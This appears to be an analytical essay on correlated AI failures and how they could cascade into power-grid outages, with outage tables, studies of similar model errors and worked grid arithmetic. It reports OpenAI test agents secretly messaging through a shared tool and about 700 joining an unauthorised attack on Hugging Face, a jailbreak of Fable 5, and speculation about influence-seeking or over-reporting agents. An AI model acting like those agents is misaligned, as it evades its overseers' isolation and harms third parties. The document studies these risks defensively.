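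Google and Microsoft both released their faulty code gradually, but this did not prevent the outages. Google's code failed only when it received an unusual, blank policy, and Microsoft's failed only under heavier traffic than it met during the rollout. By the time those conditions occurred, the code had been deployed everywhere. Microsoft's tests had also used different traffic and less powerful servers. A gradual rollout catches faults that appear quickly under ordinary conditions, so companies also need to test their code under unusual conditions. Google plans to release new data in stages as well as new code, which would have kept the blank policy from reaching every region in seconds.

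Random delays work well when a fixed number of machines restart together. If 10,000 programs each send one request to a database that can answer 1,000 a second, starting them all at once gives the database ten seconds of work immediately. Starting them at random times over 20 seconds lowers the average load to 500 requests a second.

When 700 new users arrive each second, delaying retries isn't enough to end the overload. If each user still makes three attempts, the service receives an average of 2,100 requests a second, however widely the attempts are spread. The programs have to make fewer attempts, and limiting retries to 10% of their normal requests would reduce the total to 770 a second, which the service can handle.

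Engineers at Amazon and Google both limited the load before their systems recovered. We don't know how the recoveries would have gone without the limits, but a limit acts directly on the overload. Like load shedding on a power grid, it denies service to some customers. AWS was still turning away requests to start new machines hours after it had renewed the leases. It began to relax the limits at 11:23 and had removed them by 13:50. When Microsoft's Azure cloud failed on 29 October 2025, Boston University told staff and students in *RESOLVED* (2025) that the recovery was deliberately gradual to avoid overloading the services as they returned.

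Automatic protection may need limits too. Removing one faulty server or redirecting its traffic usually helps, but doing the same for hundreds at once can overload the rest. AWS is adding a cap on how much capacity one load balancer, which shares traffic among servers, can remove when health checks fail. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) says Microsoft will divide its gateway into smaller sections so that an overload in one can spread to fewer servers.

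These measures help little if engineers have never practised a full restart. AWS had no established procedure for recovering its lease system from the collapse, and its engineers spent nearly two hours trying other remedies before limiting the load. The company is now building tests of that recovery.

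## Why copies of an AI system can fail together

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write answers, plans and computer code. Most organisations use one by sending requests over the internet to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, whose computers run many copies of the model at once. Every copy has the same weights, the numbers the model learned in training, but works on a different task.

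Suppose 100 waterworks each use a copy of one model to decide when to run their pumps overnight. All 100 lose their schedules if the provider has an outage or withdraws the model. An update from the provider could also make every copy misread the tank levels. Even without an update, all the copies could misunderstand the same badly worded notice about electricity prices. Or one copy could write a wrong conclusion in a shared log, and the others could read it and act on it. Only this last case is a cascade, because one copy's mistake leads the others to make mistakes, while the other cases are common-cause failures.

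### Outages and withdrawals

An outage affects every copy running on the failed computers, whatever customers were using those copies for. The table lists some interruptions in 2026 for which the provider gave a cause.

| Date | What failed | How long | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Some requests to OpenAI's models | about 30 minutes | Many queued actions ran at once |
| 12 June | Claude Fable 5 | about 18 days | A government order |
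| 25 July | ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's API, for some users | 51 minutes, then 34 | An incompatible update |
| 3 September | Grok | about 3.5 hours | An outage at a computing centre |
| 3 September | ChatGPT and Codex, for some users | 34 minutes | A routing error |

(Codex is a programming tool, and the API is the interface through which other companies' software sends requests.)

The March incident was a problem of timing. OpenAI (2026) says an internal scheduler ran a large batch of waiting infrastructure actions at once, which temporarily reduced the capacity available to its models. The same actions would probably have done little harm if they had been spread over a few hours.

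On 25 July, an update changed how requests travelled inside OpenAI's systems and cut off a service that several products used to log users in and fetch their data. ChatGPT, Codex and the API had errors at the same time, so switching between them helped little. According to OpenAI (2026), engineers reversed the update, but a bug prevented them from blocking it properly, and an automatic system installed it again. The second disruption began 94 minutes after the first ended.

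The longest interruption resulted from a government order, not a technical fault. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company released the model on 9 June, and on 12 June the US government banned access by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Willison (2026) quotes the company's statement that the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and did not affect its other models. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, though customers using the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud may have waited longer.

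Fable 5 was only three days old, so few organisations can have depended on it yet, and those that did could go back to an older Claude model. Withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses had used for a year would be more disruptive. Buying the same model through two cloud companies would not have helped, and engineers could not have shortened the wait.

### Three services on one morning

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had trouble at the same time. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages of one service were common but that it was unusual for all three to go down together.

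Grok failed first, at 6:30 am Pacific time, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, blamed its computing centre in Memphis. OpenAI reported a routing error from about 7:43 to 8:17, and Anthropic reported an infrastructure issue whose effects ended by 9:16, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

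Claude and Grok may have shared a supplier. In May, Anthropic had announced a deal to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by SpaceX. SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners" for the Memphis outage but didn't name them. Anthropic's "infrastructure issue" could have been the Memphis outage or something else. Xinhua found no public confirmation of a common cause.

ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports another theory, from users of the social network X, that people who lost Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. That would be a cascade, because the failure of some services would have increased the load on another. A routing error doesn't fit this theory well. ChatGPT and Codex had a second period of errors later that day, and OpenAI gave no cause for it in its status notice.

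Services can also have trouble at the same time by coincidence. If each of three services had trouble 1% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be in trouble together for about 32 seconds a year. Real outages overlap more than that because traffic is heaviest, and engineers make changes, during the same working hours.

A customer who pays a second provider for a backup may not know whether both providers rent computers in the same building.

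### Changes that reach every copy

A provider can change a model's weights, its standing instructions, the filters around it or the software that runs it. Customers usually receive the change without doing anything, and the service may keep running while its behaviour changes.

Fable 5 returned in July with a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks those that look dangerous. Amazon researchers had found a way to word requests that got the model to identify software security flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. A programming task that Fable 5 handled on 11 June might have gone to Opus 4.8 on 2 July. Anthropic intended and announced this change, so it was not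 a failure, but an unintended change could reach every customer in the same way.

Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. Customers can find this harder to deal with than an outage, because a program can switch to a backup when it gets no answer but usually carries on when the answer is only slightly worse.

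Central control also makes repairs faster. After the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, technicians had to repair many computers by hand, whereas OpenAI reversed its July update for every user within an hour. An organisation that runs a model on its own computers avoids surprise changes, but it has to install every correction itself.

### The same input and the same mistake

Two copies with the same weights and the same input calculate the same probabilities for each possible next word, apart from small rounding differences. Most services then choose at random among the more likely words, so the wording of the answers varies. But if the model assigns a 99% probability to a wrong answer, nearly every copy will give that answer.

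Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI system each make one decision a day and are wrong 1% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, about ten copies are wrong on a typical day. If they all receive the same input and always give the same answer, all 1,000 are wrong on one day in 100 and none are wrong on the other 99. The average is ten wrong decisions a day in both cases, and testing a single copy would give the same 1% error rate.

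An attacker can exploit this similarity, because a prompt that gets past one copy's safeguards will probably work on the others. This is why one report from Amazon's researchers could affect every user of Fable 5.

### How alike different models are

An operator might try to avoid shared mistakes by using models from several companies. Researchers have tested this idea mostly with multiple-choice questions, where they can easily check whether two wrong answers are the same.

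In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers from two public leaderboards, HuggingFace's and Stanford's Helm. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
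| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

The chance figures assume that a model picks among the wrong options at random. A question with four options has three wrong ones, so two models that are both wrong would agree a third of the time. Most of the HuggingFace questions had ten options, which makes chance agreement rarer. To compare the leaderboards, we can divide the agreement above chance by the most there could be:

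HuggingFace: (0.423 − 0.127) ÷ (1 − 0.127) ≈ 0.34

Helm: (0.600 − 0.333) ÷ (1 − 0.333) ≈ 0.40

The two results are therefore closer than the raw percentages suggest.

Changing the supplier made a fairly small difference on Helm, where two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than a similar pair from different companies. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, since models agreed about 13.5 points more often if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HuggingFace, a shared company added 6.6 points, a shared basic design added 7.6, and the same rise in accuracy added about 5.

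Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models, but agreement that close suggests a hidden connection. A customer who bought both might have gained almost no diversity.

The chance baseline is probably too low, though. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, for people as well as for models. If one wrong option attracted 70% of the errors and two others 15% each, two unrelated models would agree 53.5% of the time when both were wrong (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²), instead of 33.3%. So part of the agreement may come from the questions rather than from similarities in how companies build their models, and using more suppliers wouldn't remove that part.

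The measure shows whether two models' errors match when both are wrong, but it also leaves out how often both are wrong on the same question. Whether the errors match matters when they can cancel out. Suppose two schedulers misjudge the evening peak. Their effects on demand partly offset each other if one charges a battery too early and the other too late, but add up if both are too late.

Kim and colleagues also asked 20 models to rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with their own. For an average pair of models from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation could come from the human ratings, because an odd human rating would make all the models look wrong in the same direction.

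They then simulated employers who each picked one of these models at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. Even with 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if each employer had chosen applicants at random. Employers who all ranked applicants perfectly would reject the same 75%, so the difference doesn't mean the models misjudged the additional applicants who got no interview.

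### More accurate models, more similar mistakes

Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two models would give the same answer if they were independent but just as accurate. If two models are each right 90% of the time on questions with ten options, they would by chance both be right 81% of the time and give the same wrong answer 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.1% of the time, so chance agreement is about 81.1%. κ is 0 when models agree no more than chance and 1 when they always agree. If these two models actually agree 87% of the time, κ is about 0.31. Goel and colleagues calculate observed agreement from the probability each model gives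 to every option, so their κ also reflects how confident the models are.

They used this measure on 130 models and two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on hard questions, so question difficulty explained little of the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

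Newer models have since replaced those used in both studies, and the multiple-choice format may hide differences that would appear in a long plan or a computer program. If the trend has continued, today's models make more similar mistakes than these did. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models more recently. When several of them got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 60% on Helm, because the questions differ and the way of counting may too.

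*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had picked wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, so the models all made the same mistake on some of these questions and a variety of mistakes on others.

### Votes and second opinions

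Organisations sometimes ask several models the same question and take the majority answer. If 15 models are each right only 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 95% of the time. In the Colombian study, the majority answer from 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the study takes as a sign that the group "knows" the answer. That seems too generous, because if each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

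A second model can also check the first one's work, but it may make the same errors. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, a Qwen model, marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67%, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. Google's London data centre had a similar problem when its standby generator controller, which ran the same logic as the main one, failed in the same way.

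### Copies that influence one another

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions on a computer. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared tool. About 700 of those agents joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, the company that runs the leaderboard mentioned above.

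The agents' similarity explains part of this. They ran on a small number of OpenAI models, and those that first looked for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task. Similarity alone could have produced hundreds of separate attempts at the same trick.

The messages show that the agents also affected one another. One coordinating agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of their work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to that coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own task to collect information for the group, and together the agents reached milestones that METR judged impossible for an agent working alone. One agent's action therefore made further actions by others more likely, as in a cascade.

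We can't calculate a propagation rate from the growth in numbers, because OpenAI launched more agents during the exchange. Many joined because they had just started running, and we don't know how many would have attacked Hugging Face without any messages.

Agents running on different models took part. Redwood Research (2026), whose researcher worked on the investigation, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to a model called GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of the rest presumably came from an internal OpenAI model that the company described as highly persistent. The behavior of such agents in a hacking test is poor evidence of how a scheduling assistant at a waterworks would behave. METR also relied heavily on AI tools to read the long records, and it called those tools often unreliable. The incident does show that copies may be able to communicate through a shared tool even when their owner believes they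 are separate.

Copies can also influence one another without exchanging messages. If thousands of them schedule car charging for the cheapest hour, the extra demand can change the price they all use for their next decision.

### When context keeps copies apart

A copy's context is everything it receives besides its weights, such as instructions, measurements, earlier messages and access to tools. Copies of one model can act very differently if their contexts differ. Most of the agents OpenAI launched in July never used the message exchange. At least one that learned of the attack declined to take part because it judged the plan malicious, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the forum version of METR's report.

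Infrastructure operators could benefit from such differences. Two waterworks with different tank levels need different pumping schedules, and a mistake in handling nearly empty tanks affects only the sites that have them. The protection is weaker if a vendor gives all its customers the same instructions and weather forecast.

A large event can also make the contexts of an AI system's copies alike. Thermostats show the same effect after a long winter power cut, when many homes are cold and their heating turns on at once. The copies might act independently for months and then all receive the same emergency price or storm warning. Tests on ordinary days would therefore underestimate how similarly they could act. Different contexts also do not protect the copies from an outage at their shared provider.

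### What AI does in infrastructure today

The effect of a shared failure on a power grid or a waterworks depends on what the AI system is allowed to do there. There is much less evidence about what these systems are allowed to do than about outages.

Grid operators have for years used machine learning, the family of methods that includes language models, to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar plants. These forecasting programs are usually specialised, so an outage at ChatGPT wouldn't stop them, but programs that use the same weather data could still make the same error. Language models are better suited to advisory work, such as searching manuals or drafting reports, where a person can reject a bad answer. Scheduling software for batteries, heating and car chargers can act without a person approving each action, but much of it follows ordinary optimisation rules.

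Software maintenance is the best-documented use here. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity, which includes finding flaws in software before attackers do. The partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose clouds are themselves infrastructure. The June order interrupted access to Mythos 5 too, and some American organisations got it back before Fable 5 returned. If a model adds a flaw to a program or misses one, the flaw can remain in the equipment that runs the program after the AI service stops, even if that equipment has no connection to an AI provider.

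Examples of AI controlling infrastructure directly are harder to find. In 2018 Google let an AI system run the cooling in some of its data centres, with staff able to take over. The relays and automatic load shedding in the blackouts described earlier, from Ohio to Spain, followed fixed settings. The EU's AI Act classes AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity as high-risk, so lawmakers expected such systems to exist. We can't infer from this how many operators have installed one.

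In the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* (2026) classes an outage in July as the failure of a commercial service, not a disruption of critical infrastructure. This is weak evidence that infrastructure doesn't depend on Claude, because the label describes the service that failed without identifying the customers who were using it.

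## How simultaneous AI failures could start an infrastructure cascade

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a hypothetical future in which automated systems run much of the economy, the police and the armed forces. A natural disaster, a war or a cyberattack puts a few of these systems in conditions unlike those in their training, and they begin to fail. Their failures, along with mistakes by frightened people, make the disturbance worse, so more systems face unfamiliar conditions and fail too.

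Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought training might produce systems that seek influence, because behaving well in training is a good way to gain it. Once people could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation, such systems would have less reason to keep behaving well. One reader objected that the most influential systems would try to prevent a catastrophe because they would have the most to lose. Another replied that the systems might expect to gain more from the chaos, like the military commanders who became warlords in China.

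The cascade could start either way, because a scheduling program that doesn't seek influence can still fail under unusual enough conditions. Christiano's post is conjecture. He wrote that any precise picture of a catastrophe was bound to be highly unlikely, and in the comments he said his median expectation was that people would avoid one.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) raises the same concern about AI agents, warning that the failures of connected agents may become correlated in ways nobody anticipated. It also points out that developers usually test a system against a malicious human user, which doesn't show how the system behaves among other agents. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, includes cascading failures in its definition of multi-agent risks. One comment in the study warns that agents could exploit weaknesses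 faster than people can intervene, and another describes multi-agent systems as mainly a catalyst for other risks. These expert judgements don't show how often such failures happen.

### Four premises

Without the motive, the argument needs four premises:

1. Many copies of an AI system act on infrastructure whose parts share loads or depend on one another.
2. Many of the copies fail within one recovery time.
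3. Their combined effect exceeds the reserves.
4. The fallbacks share the fault or act too late.

If all four conditions hold, the first failures cause others and a cascade begins. Equipment other than AI systems has already met versions of the first three. In Virginia, for example, data centres with similar settings disconnected together and the voltage rose, apparently causing more to disconnect. AI systems have not met all four conditions in any recorded event.

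It would be a mistake to treat the premises as independent. If each had a one in ten chance of being true, independently of the rest, all four would hold once in 10,000 cases. But one shared fault could make many copies fail, push their effect past the reserves and disable the backup. If the last three premises always came true together, the chance would be one in 100. (These probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.)

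### A thousand schedulers

Suppose 1,000 AI agents each schedule 20 MW of flexible demand in Continental Europe, for a total of 20,000 MW. Flexible demand is electricity use that customers can move to another hour, such as charging cars or cooling a warehouse.

The region's grid operators keep a fast reserve that responds automatically when the frequency moves away from 50 hertz. ENTSO-E's *Explanatory Note for FCR Dimensioning* puts it at 3,000 MW in each direction and says this had proved enough. The figure represents the worst combination of outages the operators expected, according to a text published by the Italian energy regulator, ARERA (2025).

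The operators have since replaced this rule with a probabilistic method, according to their *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves*. In a comment that ENTSO-E (2023) replied to, the French utility EDF describes the required amount as the larger of 3,000 MW and another figure, so 3,000 MW is probably still the minimum.

To see what an error does to the frequency, suppose the grid supplies 300,000 MW and all the fast reserve is in use once the frequency has fallen by 0.2 hertz. Many motors use less power when they turn more slowly, so suppose also that total demand falls by 1%, or 3,000 MW, for each hertz. For falls of more than 0.2 hertz,

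extra demand = 3,000 MW + 3,000 MW × fall in hertz.

| Agents wrong at once | Extra demand | Frequency settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 MW | 49.999 hertz |
| 150 | 3,000 MW | 49.83 hertz |
| 200 | 4,000 MW | 49.67 hertz |
| 300 | 6,000 MW | 49.00 hertz |

One error has almost no effect on the grid. The grid can also absorb 1,000 errors spread over a year. If each took an hour to correct, an average of 0.11 agents would be wrong at any moment, and the chance of more than 150 independent errors occurring at once would be negligible.

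If 200 agents move their demand into the same minute, the extra 4,000 MW exceeds the fast reserve by a third, but the grid doesn't necessarily collapse. In this model, it would take about 300 agents to trigger automatic load shedding if shedding starts at 49 hertz. Virginia's data centres cut demand by a net 3,779 MW in July 2026 and the grid kept running, though that was a different grid and demand fell instead of rising.

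The speed of the change also matters. If the 200 agents move their demand over an hour, demand rises by only 67 MW a minute. Slower reserves can then take over from the fast reserve, including some that operators start by hand within 15 minutes.

The table leaves out the brief dip before the frequency settles and treats the whole grid as one pool. If all 200 agents served one city, the lines into it might overload even though the continent had spare power.

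### Two ways the evening could end

Suppose 200 AI agents misread the same electricity price notice and switch on 4,000 MW of demand at 18:00. The grid's frequency settles at 49.67 hertz, with all the fast reserve in use. Before slower reserves can replace it, a separate fault disconnects power stations producing 3,000 MW. The grid could have survived either event alone.

The shortfall is now 7,000 MW, which would lower the frequency to 48.67 hertz. But at 49 hertz, relays disconnect customers using 6,000 MW. That leaves a shortfall of 1,000 MW, well within the fast reserve, and the frequency recovers to about 49.94 hertz.

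In the first version of the evening, the failure stops there. The other generators stay connected, engineers correct the 200 agents, and everybody has power again by 19:00. Customers have gone without 6,000 megawatt-hours of electricity. Mobile-phone masts on the disconnected circuits run on their batteries throughout the outage.

In the second version, the disconnected circuits also supply the network equipment through which the agents control car chargers and heaters. Each device keeps its last instruction, so it will switch on again when its power returns, and engineers can't correct the instruction remotely. Operators therefore reconnect customers in small blocks and check the load after each block. Reconnecting everyone this way takes ten hours.

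The masts' batteries last four hours, so from 22:00 the masts begin to fail and repair crews can no longer phone the control room. This loss of communications slows the return of power. If the last customers wait the full ten hours for power, their phones may be out for six.

Parts of this scenario have happened. Load shedding has contained real power shortages, and lost data made it harder to coordinate repairs after Italy's 2003 blackout. The frequencies come from the simple model above. It is conjecture that AI agents would cause the first 4,000 MW shortfall, and that devices that lost contact would keep following a faulty instruction.

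### How much AI controls

The most obvious objection is that AI mostly gives advice. According to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon are testing AI tools for grid operators. A researcher there says the aim is to augment human oversight. Few examples of AI directly controlling infrastructure are public, so the first premise is mostly unproven today.

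Flexible demand comes closest to being a case where many sites depend on the same AI model. *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, from the research institute RAND, describes AI applications that automatically adjust heating and cooling in buildings or move demand to cheaper hours, and says both have started to come online in recent years. That doesn't show that thousands of sites use the same model, or that anything like 20,000 MW depends on one.

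Advice can also have a combined effect if people usually accept it. If the 200 faulty agents only made recommendations, people would have to reject the advice of at least 50 agents to keep the extra demand within 3,000 MW. That should be easy if the error is absurd, but it would be harder if the advice looked normal at each site and became dangerous only in combination.

People were quick to suspect AI in two recent failures. Microsoft's email outage began on 12 November 2026, and the next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departing flights in the United States. Microsoft said its outage had nothing to do with AI agents, and the FAA's administrator said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026).

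The flight stoppage, which lasted almost five hours, did involve a fault that spread. NDTV Profit's *One Router, Over 9,000 Canceled Flights* (2026) reports that a newly installed router made more than 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and that the disruption affected 17 of the FAA's 22 en-route control centres. Ordinary equipment can spread a fault quickly through a network, so a cascade in an organisation that uses AI is not evidence that AI started it.

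### Protection that doesn't use AI

Protection relays have fixed settings and would keep working if every AI system stopped or went wrong, so the fourth premise is hard to satisfy for a power shortage.

In the model above, even an error by all 1,000 agents would not necessarily black out the grid, though many people would lose power. The error would add 20,000 MW of demand. At 49 hertz, the fast reserve and the slower motors would cover 6,000 MW of that. Load shedding would have to cover the other 14,000 MW, which is less than 5% of demand.

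The calculation assumes that the generators stay connected while the frequency falls, but many disconnected in North America in August 2003. Load shedding also can't correct high voltage, as the 2025 blackout in Spain showed. Voltage could rise if 200 agents switched off 4,000 MW instead of switching it on.

Relays are a good fallback partly because they have little in common with the agents. Using several protections helps only to the extent that they don't fail under the same conditions, a point Dung and Mai (2025) make about AI safety techniques in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If three protections each fail 10% of the time, all three fail together 0.1% of the time when their failures are independent, but 10% of the time, the same as a single protection, when they always fail together.

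The paper is about AI safety methods, but its arithmetic applies to any backup. If a scheduling model misreads a price notice, a second copy of the model probably will too, but a relay with a fixed setting won't.

### Errors that cancel

Another objection is that copies with different contexts will often make different errors, some adding demand and others removing it.

Suppose 400 agents are wrong at the same time and each is equally likely to add or remove 20 MW. The errors mostly cancel, leaving a typical net change of

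20 MW × √400 = 400 MW.

If all 400 agents add demand, the total rises by 8,000 MW. The same number of agents are wrong in both cases, but the change exceeds the reserve only in this one.

This objection is strong on ordinary days but weaker in an emergency, when the copies' contexts become more alike. The second premise also doesn't require every copy to agree. In the example, 151 of the 1,000 agents erring in the same direction is enough to exceed the fast reserve if the others behave normally. We have no measurements of how often agents in real energy systems would err together on that scale.

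### Noticing the failure and switching it off

Control rooms would notice a sudden 4,000 MW rise in demand within seconds, because the grid's frequency would fall. An AI provider can stop or change every copy of a model centrally. If engineers stopped the 200 agents at 18:05 and the power stations failed at 18:10, the grid would have its fast reserve back in time.

People can't act quickly enough to help in the first few seconds of such an event, so the reserve still has to cover that time. But they can shorten the recovery, which also shortens the period in which a second failure is dangerous.

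However, switching the agents off is a safe fallback only if somebody has checked what all the devices will do afterward. Suppose other generators have already raised their output by 4,000 MW to meet the false demand. If all 200 agents then stop at the same time, the grid has 4,000 MW too much generation. Or suppose every device returns to a basic timer that starts charging at midnight. Switching off the whole fleet would then protect the grid in the evening but add as much as 20,000 MW of demand at midnight.

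Donald Hobson, commenting on Christiano's post, argued that failures in some systems, together with simulated ones, would teach people how the rest go wrong. He also expected mistrust after major failures to slow deployment. Christiano had already warned in the post that if people fix every small failure quickly, they may never see a medium-sized one that makes them prepare for a large one.

Since Hobson wrote that, several shared software failures, including the CrowdStrike and Amazon outages, have served as medium-sized warnings. His view therefore looks reasonable for accidental faults, but it depends on engineers applying the lesson to systems that have not failed yet, and the next fault may have a different trigger.

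### Errors that nobody notices

The opposite objection is that the concern should be slow failures rather than sudden ones, because slow failures can use up the reserves without setting off an alarm.

Suppose each agent also promises to switch off its 20 MW if the grid runs short. The agents make 1,000 false promises a year, at random times, and each goes unnoticed for two months. The average number in force at any moment is

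1,000 × 2 ÷ 12 ≈ 167.

About 3,300 MW of promised help therefore doesn't exist. Operators may find this out only on the evening they call for it.

These errors began months apart, but they count as simultaneous because nobody had started to correct the earlier ones when the later ones occurred. If operators tested every promise once a month, an error would last half a month on average, and the missing power would fall to only about 830 MW.

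A visible error can do less harm than a hidden one that lasts as long. If an agent charges cars at the wrong hour every evening for two months, grid operators see the demand in their measurements and plan for it. An error in an unused backup doesn't appear in those measurements.

Christiano's slower scenario suggests one way such errors might arise. He worried that AI systems would pursue what people can easily measure, such as the number of reported crimes, instead of what they want, such as less crime. An agent rewarded for the amount of backup it reports might likewise learn to overstate it. There is no recorded case of this on a power grid. But the general objection is sound, so tests for sudden failures should check the reserves as well as the agents.

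### Mixed models

Operators could divide the agents among several AI models, so that a fault in one doesn't affect the rest.

| Models in equal use | Agents per model | Extra demand if one model fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20,000 MW |
| 5 | 200 | 4,000 MW |
| 7 | about 143 | about 2,860 MW |
| 10 | 100 | 2,000 MW |

In this example, it takes seven models to keep the failure of any one within the fast reserve. With two suppliers, a single fault could still affect 10,000 MW.

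Suppose ten models each have one fault a year, lasting an hour. If the faults are independent, two overlap about once a century. If one fault in ten also affects a second model, two models fail together about once a year, causing a 4,000 MW error. The benefit of using several models therefore depends much more on how similar their errors are than on the number of suppliers. Tests of language models, mostly using multiple-choice questions, have found considerable similarity in their errors.

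Using ten models instead of one also raises the number of faults from one a year to ten, and each fault temporarily uses up two-thirds of the fast reserve. Someone has to test and maintain all ten models, and some will be less accurate than the best one.

Systems that combine different AI models may have trouble even when nothing is faulty. RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a power grid and found that its performance began to decline as more operators gained AI. Operators without AI struggled to respond to the unexpected decisions of those with it. The simulations didn't compare different AI models, so we can't tell from them whether combining models would cause the same problem. The results are still a reason to test the combination as well as each part.

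### Staggered model changes

If a new model version reaches 50 agents a day, the first day exposes 1,000 MW and the full rollout takes 20 days. After three days, 150 agents have the new version, and a shared error would use up the whole 3,000 MW reserve. Staggering the rollout keeps the error within the reserve only if the fault becomes apparent by then.

Faults that need a rare trigger may not appear during a staged rollout, as happened in the Google and Microsoft outages. Operators can partly make up for this by running the new version on records of past storms before it controls anything.

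The old version also has to remain available. If a provider withdraws it on a fixed date, every customer still using it has to switch on the same day. Keeping two versions running costs money, and an urgent correction may have to go out faster, which leaves less time to find faults in it.

The FAA's network failed shortly after the agency switched on new planning software. In *Three Days After Expanding Its SMART Planning Platform Nationwide*, Barrientos (2026) reports that the software had reached all 22 control centres on 10 November and asks whether such systems should be introduced in stages. The software recommends routes and schedules, and controllers decide whether to follow them. The FAA and the developer denied that it caused the disruption, and the timing alone doesn't prove them wrong. A staged rollout would not have stopped a router fault from affecting 17 centres, so the network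 needed its own barriers against such faults.

### Limits on combined action

A limit of 20 MW on each agent doesn't prevent the 4,000 MW error, because all 200 agents stay within it. The limit has to account for their combined actions.

Limiting how fast each site can change its demand is simpler than having a central computer approve every change to keep the total below 3,000 MW. If that computer or its connection failed, all 1,000 agents would lose the same service at once. With a limit of 0.2 MW a minute per site, 1,000 agents acting together could add only 200 MW a minute. Adding 3,000 MW would take them 15 minutes, which is long enough for operators to start their manual reserves.

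This limit acts on the third premise whatever the agents got wrong, so engineers needn't predict the error. It works best in separate, simple equipment at each site, where a faulty agent can't alter it. (If every site buys the same limiter, a bad update to the limiters could affect them all.)

The drawback is that a site now takes 100 minutes to move its full 20 MW. Flexible demand is valuable partly because it can respond quickly when a power station fails. In RAND's model of a bitterly cold week in Europe, AI that moved demand to other hours improved energy reserves and prevented sharp fluctuations. A strict limit would reduce that benefit.

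Operators could let sites reduce their demand quickly when the frequency is low. Each site should measure the frequency itself, because a false emergency message could otherwise switch off 20,000 MW at once. This exception would make the limiters more complicated, and somebody would have to test them together.

### Practised manual operation

People can take over from a failed agent if they know how and if there are enough of them. Suppose a company has 200 agents, one per site, and four operators who each need 15 minutes to write a safe schedule for a site. If all 200 agents fail together, the last site waits 12 and a half hours for its schedule.

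The company can shorten this by preparing a basic schedule for every site in advance, with different start times so that the fallback doesn't cause another jump. The sites should store these schedules locally, because the operators may have no network when they need them. Staff also have to practise, to avoid working out a procedure during the failure, as Amazon's engineers did in October 2025.

Suppose each site runs without AI for one day a month. In RAND's model, AI control of heating and cooling reduced average costs by around 10%. A site that would spend €1 million a year on electricity without AI would therefore lose about €3,300 in savings over the 12 days, plus the cost of staff time. The exercises could also go wrong, so it would be sensible to hold them on different days at different sites and to avoid cold spells.
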